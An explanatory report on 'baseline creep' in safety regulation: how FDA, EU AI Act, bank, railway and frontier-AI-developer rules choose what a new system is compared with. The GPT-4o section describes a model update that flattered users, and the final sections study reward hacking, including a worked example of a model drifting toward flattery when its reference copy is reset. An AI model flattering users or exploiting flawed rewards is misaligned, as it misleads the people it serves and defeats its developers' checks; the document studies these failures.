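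Congress did prevent one form of baseline creep when it wrote change plans into law in December 2022. A manufacturer's predicate must be the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. If the triage classifier falls from 0.90 to 0.88 within its plan, a competitor must still compare its product with the 0.90 version.

### Chains of similar devices

The predicate for a new device may have reached the market by comparison with an older one, and this chain can go back decades. Each manufacturer has to show only that its device is as safe and effective as its predicate, so nobody has to compare the newest device with the first.

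Chains of drug trials carry the same risk of bio-creep, but old placebo trials can still serve as a reference. Many devices never had a placebo trial, so a long chain of devices may have no firm starting point for comparison.

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced these chains for AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices came directly from a predicate with no AI component. The AI's task also changed often along the chains, especially in radiology, and the researchers regard this as a safety concern.

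A change of task makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose a program that measures the size of a lung nodule is the predicate for one that marks suspicious nodules, which in turn is the predicate for a third that decides which scans a radiologist reads first. The first program is judged by its error in millimetres and the third by its rate of missed emergencies, so the losses cannot be added up on a common score. The total variation distance and the non-inferiority margin both require such a score.

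The study is weaker evidence of actual decline because it traced the devices' ancestry but did not measure their accuracy, and later devices in a chain may well be better than earlier ones. It also found few recalls that might have involved the AI components. This is mildly reassuring, although a gradual loss of sensitivity would not quickly lead to a recall.

### The EU AI Act and the first conformity assessment

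The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in medical devices, hiring and education. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. For most uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself.

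Under the EU AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definition as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the requirements or modifies the intended purpose. The changed system is therefore compared with what the provider assessed at the start.

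Recital 128 of the Act adds that a system changed in this way should count as a new one. Its new assessment then becomes the reference for later changes, so in effect the provider can re-baseline only through a full reassessment.

The Act is less clear about small changes. The definition refers to "a change" and doesn't mention a series of them. Suppose the triage classifier's provider assessed its sensitivity at 0.90 and declared that it would not fall below 0.85. If each monthly update lowers sensitivity by 0.01, the sixth brings it to 0.84. Comparing the current version with the first assessment would reveal the problem, but a provider who checks only whether each month's loss of 0.01 affects compliance may conclude every time that it doesn't.

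Measuring from the first assessment fits the wording better, because checking whether a change was foreseen in that assessment requires going back to it. EU product law also supports this reading. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, traces the concept of substantial modification to the Commission's "Blue Guide" on product rules. Under the guide, a modification is substantial if, among other conditions, it alters a product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment didn't foresee. The Cyber Resilience Act has a very similar definition, and the test in draft Commission guidance on that act is likewise whether a software update brings risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. But the Blue Guide is not binding, and the cybersecurity guidance was still a draft.

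Routine updates are the main grey area. Schnurr describes a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants and periodically retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but each retraining may slightly shift accuracy between demographic groups. In a second variant, the retailer leaves the model alone but lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page. In a third, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model. Schnurr doesn't think the Act settles whether these changes count as substantial modifications, and suggests that the Commission publish criteria, performance thresholds where feasible, and lists of examples. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines.

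### Changes fixed in advance under the AI Act

The Act has its own version of the change plan. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant.

Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A provider that defines the first assessment broadly can make more changes later without a new one. For the triage classifier, it might state that retraining will keep sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.95, or between 0.75 and 0.95. With the wider range, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would be a planned change. Either range limits the total decline, but a promise that each version will be close to its predecessor would not, and Article 43(4) does not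 specify which kind of limit the provider must use. The requirement to stay in compliance ought to rule out such a promise, provided somebody checks the current version against the requirements and not just against last month's version.

Approving each system separately can also miss a change in how the systems work together. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital with four linked systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for its warnings after surgery, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer data, as its plan allows, and accuracy improves for elderly patients. But a given risk score now means something different, and the warning system may begin to miss deteriorating patients although nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has made a substantial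 modification. A hospital would find the problem only by comparing the whole pathway's results with those from before the update.

Schnurr notes that general-purpose AI systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a changed system with. The models behind them fall under separate rules and a code of practice.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July but left its definition of a substantial modification unchanged. The regulation's recitals describe corrections to Article 43(3), which covers assessment procedures for regulated products, but none to Article 43(4). If a system is both a regulated product and on the Annex III list, as an emergency triage device may be, its provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law.

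The larger change is that the high-risk requirements, which were due to start applying in August 2026, have been delayed, partly because technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that a standard on quality management came out that month and that the rest were still in development. Until the rest appear, providers have little guidance for judging whether an update affects compliance.

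The delay matters for baseline creep because the Act exempts some older systems from conformity assessment. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it may keep selling that type and model without an assessment, as long as the design remains unchanged. A "significant change" to the design ends the exemption. The recital does not cover changes too small to be significant, and a monthly retraining could easily be one. A provider could argue that each update is minor and the exemption continues. Such a system would have no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline, so a regulator who wanted to add up the updates would first have to establish what the design was on the cut-off date.

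The amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for providers' plans for monitoring systems after release. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. For now, each provider decides whether to compare new data with the data from the first assessment or with last month's.

### US banks and expected performance

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which transactions look suspicious. For fifteen years, the main US guidance on managing these models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17, 2026. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the same text and withdrew their earlier guidance,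 as they announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional AI, such as a decision tree that produces credit scores, but leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an article from the consultancy CRA.

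Under this guidance, a bank compares a model's performance with its expected performance. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. The bank also compares the model's predictions with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. If errors persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

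Comparing a model with real outcomes is a better safeguard than comparing it with a previous version. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 3% do, the prediction is wrong however well it matches last year's model. The weakness is that the bank sets the threshold for acceptable performance and can change it. The agencies write that validation can reveal deterioration and also "inform judgments about acceptable performance ranges". A bank can therefore discover a decline and accept it in the same review, much as NASA's engineers accepted each new measurement of O-ring erosion.

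Suppose a bank validates its credit model every year and rebuilds it only if its AUC has fallen by more than 0.03 since the last validation. A model that lost 0.02 every year would never be rebuilt under this policy. The guidance neither recommends the policy nor advises against it. A bank that follows the older practice of computing the population stability index against the development sample would see its customers becoming less like those in the sample, but might not see the model's loss of accuracy.

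Under SR 11-7, banks were to review every model at least once a year. The guidance also recommended "parallel outcomes analysis" after an adjustment, testing both the original and the adjusted model against real outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, the bank was to consider further changes before replacing the original. The 2026 text includes neither provision. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose, the scope of changes to it and practical constraints. Benchmarking against other models is one option among several.

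Even the old test compared each adjusted model only with the one it would replace, so it resembled the Reset policy. But it required the new model to be better, not just "no worse", and evaluated both on the same outcomes, which makes a slow decline much less likely.

In the revised guidance, the agencies ask banks to consider risk "in aggregate", meaning the combined risk of several models that share data or assumptions. A bank could follow that advice closely without ever adding up five years of adjustments to one model.

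What the agencies call effective challenge is more useful. It means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change, which are roughly the qualities that the shuttle programme's reviewers lacked. Banks can largely decide for themselves whether to have such reviewers, because the guidance is not enforceable and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

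### GAMAB, the railway rule

European railways have a more demanding comparison called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). Under this principle, a new rail system's overall risk must be no higher than that of any equivalent existing system. The railway standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB as one of several ways to decide what risk is tolerable.

GAMAB has no margin for loss, so with perfect measurements it would prevent any decline in overall safety, but it would still allow one risk to rise if another fell. Suppose an existing metro line causes three deaths per billion journeys in collisions and one at the platform doors. A driverless replacement that causes one in collisions and three at the doors has the same total and passes. If passengers with limited mobility are most at risk from the doors, the replacement leaves them worse off, and every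 later system may be compared with it. The update rule in Feng and her co-authors' simulations checks each measure separately, so it would at least limit how much more dangerous the doors could become at each step.

The standard also depends on what "any equivalent existing system" means. If it means every such system, a new system must be at least as safe as the safest existing one, and the standard rises whenever someone builds a safer railway. If it means any one the builder chooses, the builder can compare the new system with the least safe one.

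Risk on railways is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a new design is truly 5% more dangerous than the existing one, and the estimate of its risk has a standard error of 10% of the existing level. The new design will look at least as safe as the existing one about 31% of the time. Accepting three such designs in a row would raise the risk by 16%. Requiring statistical proof that a design is no worse would stop most of these, but also many designs that are exactly as good.

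### The regimes compared

| Regime | Comparator | What triggers a new assessment | Are small changes added up? | Main room for baseline creep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, change to a cleared device | The last cleared version | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | Yes, since the last clearance | The manufacturer does the sum, and each clearance restarts it |
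| FDA, authorised change plan | Set by the plan; the impact assessment uses the unmodified version | A change outside the plan | In the impact assessment, before any update | Criteria that compare each update only with the one before |
| FDA, new device | The chosen predicate | Every new device needs its own clearance | No | Long chains, and tasks that change along them |
| EU AI Act, high-risk system | The first conformity assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance or intended purpose | Not stated | Judging each update alone, broad advance plans, and older systems that were never assessed |
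| US bank guidance | Expected performance and real outcomes | The bank's own thresholds and policy | Not stated | Thresholds that move with the model |
| GAMAB | Equivalent existing systems | A new system | No, but no loss is allowed at any step | Trade-offs between hazards, and errors in estimating risk |

These rules bind manufacturers, providers and banks, but customers can ask for more. The hospital could require its supplier, in the contract, to report every update's results against both January's version and the last cleared one. A supplier that follows the FDA's advice already keeps a record of its changes since the last clearance, so most of the extra work would be keeping January's version running.

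## What do developers of frontier AI models compare a new model with?

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly choose their own comparator, whereas a hospital can write one into a contract. They do so in safety frameworks, which are company policies on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. These abilities include helping someone make a biological weapon and running a large cyberattack.

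Catastrophes are too rare for a developer to calculate a new model's total risk from past cases. Developers therefore often look at marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe four possible baselines:

- People working without AI, as when testers compare a model's results on a task with a human's.
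- The world at an earlier date, for example with only the models of 2023.
- The developer's own previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute used this baseline when it tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- A competitor's model.

The first two baselines can stay fixed, but the third changes with each release by the developer, and the fourth with each release by a rival. Williams and colleagues consider the fourth unusual. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

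### How small steps add up across companies

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline applies.

The difference can be large. Suppose testers find that 10 of 100 novices can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2023. Developers A, B and C then take turns releasing models, and each new model helps 4 more novices succeed than the best model before it. All three have promised not to release a model that adds more than 5.

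| Model | Developer | Novices who succeed | Gain over the best available model | Gain over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | B | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | C | 22 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | A | 26 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | C | 46 | 4 | 36 |

All nine releases pass when compared with the best available model, but only the first passes when compared with the 2023 baseline. Developer A's second release, Model 4, would also fail a comparison with A's previous model, because it beats that model by 12. Rivals' releases in between have raised the baseline for A, so comparing with competitors is a looser test here than comparing with A's last release.

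Alaga and Chen warn that each model may look incrementally safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, raises a similar concern in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum uses the term "risk creep" for small increases in risk that never cross a threshold individually but compound over time. It also says that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everybody by releasing a risky model.

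A fixed baseline would expose the creep, but the Forum points out that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a developer who kept to an old standard could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline would also cause a permanent alarm, as it did at the hospital after the care home opened, because by Model 9 every frontier model is far over the limit. Publishing both gains would solve this. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least state which baseline they use, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

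### Why developers want to count only the added risk

Suppose A's model refuses to help plan the procedure, but anyone can download an equally capable model that will help. A's refusals then protect few people, because an attacker can use the other model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both defended competitor comparisons on roughly these grounds. Williams and colleagues suspect that cost also matters, since a less careful rival saves the time and money that safeguards take.

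Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, describes a collective action problem. The company's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

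The argument's strength depends on whether the harms from different models replace each other or add up. A terrorist may need only one helpful model, so a second may add little risk. Harm from bad medical advice adds up, because a company that weakens its safeguards exposes its own users in addition to the rival's users who are already exposed. The risk of losing control of a model also adds up. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

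Marginal risk can be small even when the absolute risk is very high. The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* gives an example with three developers and independent probabilities of 80% each. If these are the chances of causing a catastrophe, two developers together produce a 96% chance and three produce 99.2%. Each developer can therefore say, without any measurement error, that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk from the other two. The three contributions sum to 9.6 points, although a catastrophe is almost certain.

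The case for marginal risk is strongest for deliberate misuse, but Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold even there:

1. Attackers know about the riskier model.
2. They can switch to it easily.
3. They gain nothing from using both models together.

They call the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker might keep using a famous model after its developer weakens the safeguards, without learning that an obscure one would have helped. Two models with different strengths could also do more damage together than either could alone.

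A developer also has to judge its rival's model correctly, which is difficult from outside. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model definitely needed them, and a developer has less information about a rival's model than about its own. Rivals may exaggerate a model's abilities in public and not disclose some of its safeguards. Both would make the rival's model look more dangerous than it is, which would make it easier for the developer to justify weaker safeguards on its own model.

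These are arguments about what could happen. The GovAI brief documents the policies but gives no example of a company that has lowered its safeguards because of a competitor.

### What the published policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to competitors' models in theirs, explicitly or implicitly. Those six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. Microsoft considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon asked whether a model gave "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models.

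Under Meta's test, a model met the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this test fails when two equally dangerous models are available, because the scenario could still occur with one if the other were withdrawn. Williams and colleagues discuss a similar problem in liability law, in which a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner can say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

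OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. Under the framework's conditions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's model has the dangerous capability and lacks comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

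The last condition limits a race to the bottom. If two developers both follow it and judge each other correctly, they cannot keep lowering their standards in response to each other, because neither may go below the other. But a third developer with no such rule can still lower the minimum for both. The condition about overall risk doesn't stop baseline creep either, unless OpenAI compares the risk with its level at a fixed date.

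The policies themselves have changed in steps. Anthropic's first version, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. From October 2024, it could consider lowering the required safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds without equivalent measures. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. Comparing each version only with the one before shows less change than comparing the latest version with the first. Anthropic keeps a changelog going back to the first version, which makes the longer comparison easier.

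Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, didn't mention competitors. The February 2025 version said that adopting the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence in September 2025, but the framework still allowed weaker security for a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security.

Anthropic's current policy also puts some limits on the use of marginal risk. Its regular Risk Reports must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge significant absolute risk even where Anthropic's contribution is limited. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision. GovAI's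 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review of the February rewrite, notes that the reports cover both overall and marginal risk.

One threshold in the policy keeps a fixed reference. The threshold is whether a well-resourced team could use a model to replace the rare experts it would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

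Comparisons with competitors can also raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay its own work until it does. A highly capable model is one that can automate AI research to a degree the policy defines. The promise works like the best-so-far rule for the hospital's classifier, but only if Anthropic can find out what its competitors do.

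### Safe reference models in the EU code

The European Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on July 10, 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. All six companies above except Meta are on the Commission's list of signatories. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired the working groups behind the code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models. Appendix 2 of that chapter contains the most detailed rule so far on comparing one frontier model with another.

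The rule starts with a "safe reference model". A model can have this status for one type of risk, such as biological weapons, and lack it for another, such as cyberattacks. It has to meet three conditions:

1. Its developer released it before the publication of the chapter, or put it through the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
2. The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards.
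3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

A company automatically meets the second condition for its own models. It also does so for someone else's model if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. It normally wouldn't have all of this for a competitor's closed model.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it also meets three conditions. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must not know of any difference, such as in design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. Where information or measurements are uncertain, the developer must leave a wide enough safety margin.

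The developer of such a model need not arrange independent external testing for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report and the published summary. The developer must still identify risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

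Baseline creep depends largely on whether a model that skipped steps can become the reference for the next one. Suppose a developer fully assesses Model P, which scores 40 on a biology benchmark. Models Q, R and S each score one point more than the last, and the developer treats a gain of up to two points as minor. If the developer compares every model with P, the gains for Q and R count as minor, but the three-point gain for S does not. If each model could serve as the reference for the next, the developer could reach 50 after ten releases without another external test.

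The text favours comparison with P. A model released since July 2025 can be a reference only after the "full" assessment, and the chapter elsewhere describes exempted steps as parts of that assessment that the developer has yet to complete. A developer could argue that it has done everything the code required for a model exempt from external testing, and the chapter doesn't expressly reject this reading. But the chapter says that readers should interpret it in light of its purpose, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which makes the stricter reading more convincing.

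On that reading, the reference moves only when the developer fully assesses a newer model, much as an FDA clearance gives a medical device a new comparator. The developer must then show that the risk is acceptable in itself, with a safety margin. However, the developer writes the criteria for "acceptable" and could loosen them between assessments, though it would have to record the change and the reasons in a changelog that goes to the AI Office.

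The exemption for older models leaves a clearer gap, because a model released in June 2025 can be a safe reference even if nobody assessed it under the code. The exemption spares developers from going back over old products, but the first model in a chain of comparisons may then be one that is considered safe only because it has no known problems. The gap matters less for the largest new models, which score well above anything from early 2025 and so can't qualify as similarly safe. Developers are more likely to use the exemption for smaller and cheaper models.

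Another gap is that a developer may disregard "minor increases" in capability if they cause no material increase in risk. The chapter gives no number for "minor" or "material". The allowance is measured from the safe reference model, so it shouldn't grow with every release, but a developer with several safe reference models can choose the most capable one. Saturated benchmarks could also hide a large increase.

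A reference can lose its status, for instance if new evidence suggests its risks were unacceptable all along. The developer then has six months to find another safe reference for the models that depended on it, or to complete the steps it skipped for those models. Switching to another reference is reasonable if the new one has been fully assessed, but the developer could pick another pre-2025 model that hasn't been. Six months is a long time for a model that may already have millions of users, although the developer must update its report within a reasonable time if the case for the model's safety has been materially undermined.

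The chapter does allow one direct comparison with competitors. A developer doesn't have to follow its security commitment, which is meant to prevent theft of a model, if anyone can download a more capable one. Preventing theft has little value when a better model is free. But this baseline rises with open releases, so one developer's decision to publish a powerful model removes the security requirement for all weaker models.

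### What triggers a new assessment

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. If it judges that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that judgement.

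Under this wording, Anthropic measures change from the last analysed model, so small changes add up, as they do under the FDA's rule for cleared devices. But a system card, the document a developer publishes about a particular model, can count as an analysis. If Anthropic analysed the relevant risks in every system card, the baseline would change with each release. That would do little harm if each card assessed the model's risk in full, but a card that described only the difference from the previous model would allow creep until the next Risk Report. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so Anthropic decides when the trigger applies.

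Its 2024 policy was more specific. It called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements from further training. If growth is counted from the last assessment, three successive increases of 1.7 times multiply effective compute by 4.9 and trigger a new assessment, though none of them would do so alone.

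Anthropic has kept a fixed reference for its existing safeguards. It promises that its classifiers for dangerous chemical and biological requests will remain at least as robust as its initial ones. It also reports changes in its safeguards since the previous Risk Report, but the baseline for that comparison moves every few months.

Google DeepMind compares models with capability levels it defines in advance. The latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, added a lower set called tracked capability levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. A defined level works like the hospital's absolute floor. It doesn't matter how many releases it takes to reach the level, as long as Google DeepMind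 tests often enough to notice and doesn't redefine it.

OpenAI ties its assessments to major releases. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model. An internal group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether to release it. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit the EU code and Californian law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. OpenAI's thresholds, like Google DeepMind's, are levels of dangerous capability, so they can catch a gradual rise in those capabilities.

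The EU code adds its own triggers for all three companies. A developer must update its report if a model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, including through further training. If the developer made the change deliberately and wants to release the changed model, it must complete the full assessment first. It must also state in the report, in advance, which foreseeable conditions would invalidate the case for the model's safety. The baseline for these triggers is the last justified assessment, though a developer could still judge each update separately, as with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

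### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks are little help in detecting slower changes in how a model treats its users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Three days later, OpenAI began rolling back to an earlier version.

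In an account published that May, OpenAI described the tests it had run before the release. The update did well on the company's standard evaluations. Experts who tried it had mixed impressions, and some thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given a new version with those of people using another version, normally the current one. The users given the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically.

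The main test with real users therefore probably compared the new model with the version already in use, and it measured whether people liked the answers. A model can win that comparison by flattering users more. If each update only had to please users more than the last, the model could become steadily more sycophantic while every test came out well.

That is a risk of the method, but users noticed the change in the April update within days, which suggests a jump rather than a gradual shift. Comparing the update with an older model would not have been enough to help, since a test of users' preferences against the first GPT-4o, from May 2024, might have given the same favourable result. OpenAI needed a direct measure of sycophancy and a fixed limit on it.

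The account does describe small changes adding up. OpenAI had combined several adjustments to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing each adjustment against the same starting model could not reveal this, because the problem appeared only when they were combined.

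OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch even when the A/B results were good. A pass mark set relative to the version in use would still allow a slow decline over successive releases.

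## What happens when the reference model is reset during training, or the model never stops learning?

The tests described so far take place after training. Many developers also compare a language model with an earlier copy of itself at every step of training. In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, a grader scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a calculation, or a second network, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people prefer. Either can be wrong, and a model that moves far from its starting point may learn to exploit the errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

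Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the model, the reference policy, and train the model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is the frozen copy. The KL divergence, measured on the model's own answers, works as a drift score, and the coefficient β turns it into a brake. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), the copy is almost always the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which it learns from example answers.

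A KL penalty does seem to protect behaviour. When *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) added one to supervised fine-tuning in two model families, a larger penalty weight (β) generally reduced the change in alignment. But the penalty opposes every change, including improvements.

### Replacing the frozen copy

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated to cover later work, explains that with a fixed reference model, the KL term may outweigh the reward after a few hundred steps and stall training. ProRL, a 2025 method from NVIDIA, replaces the reference model with a recent snapshot of the model being trained and restarts the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

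In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA used such resets to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model over eight successive runs. Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains can't be attributed to the resets alone, because the team also added data and changed other settings between runs. Part of the gain on puzzles came from the model learning to put answers in the requested format.

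The team reset the copy when validation scores fell or stopped improving, sometimes after a sudden jump in the KL divergence. Training then recovered, as intended. But a jump in the KL divergence is also a drift alarm, and the reset returns the divergence to zero. The report gives the gains over the original model but not the total distance from it.

### What the penalty leaves out after a reset

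Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out how far resets let a model move. If training finds the best policy under the penalty, the first stage gives

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

where π₀ is the original model. The second stage starts from π₁ and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k stages,

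πₖ ∝ π₀ · exp(k·r/β)

This is also the best policy for a single run with a penalty of β/k against the original copy. Five stages with the full penalty therefore allow as much movement away from the original as one stage with a fifth of the penalty.

Suppose a flawed reward model scores flattering answers 1 and frank answers 0. The original model flatters 10% of the time, β is 1, and the developer replaces the reference model after each stage.

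| Stage | Flattering answers | KL from the current copy | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |

The model would have stopped at a flattery rate of 23% if the reference copy had stayed fixed, but with resets it ends up flattering almost everyone. Yet the last reading in the training log is about half the first, and the readings add up to only 0.42, so even their total doesn't show how far the model has drifted.

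*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training failures, warns that refreshing the reference model "changes what KL means". If the reference model is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, the guide recommends keeping it fixed and either raising the KL penalty weight, β, or stopping training earlier.

### Why not just use a weaker penalty?

Judging by the algebra, a developer could skip the resets and lower β instead. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarising Reddit posts, with a separate "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement. A one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62% of the time with a fixed reference model and 78% with resets every 200 steps. None of the lower β values they tried matched the resets, even when the comparison accounted for distance from the initial model.

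The researchers think that long training between resets moves the model to a region where the reward model is more accurate. Two models can be equally far from the original and still differ in quality, so distance is a reason to test a model again, not proof of harm. The advantage of resets also varied. On a second task, general instructions, the smallest model scored 17.4% with resets and 16.9% without, while the largest scored 49.2% with resets and 52.8% without.

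Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer another explanation. Their measure, coverage, is the average number of attempts a model needs to produce a best answer. With a fixed copy, the penalty must be weak if the model is to improve much. They construct a case in which the model then nearly stops producing the best answer, even as its average reward rises, and takes exponentially many steps to recover. Resets avoid this by allowing a strong penalty at every stage. If each stage is solved exactly, the shortfall from the best possible reward after t stages is at most

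ln(C) / (η·t)

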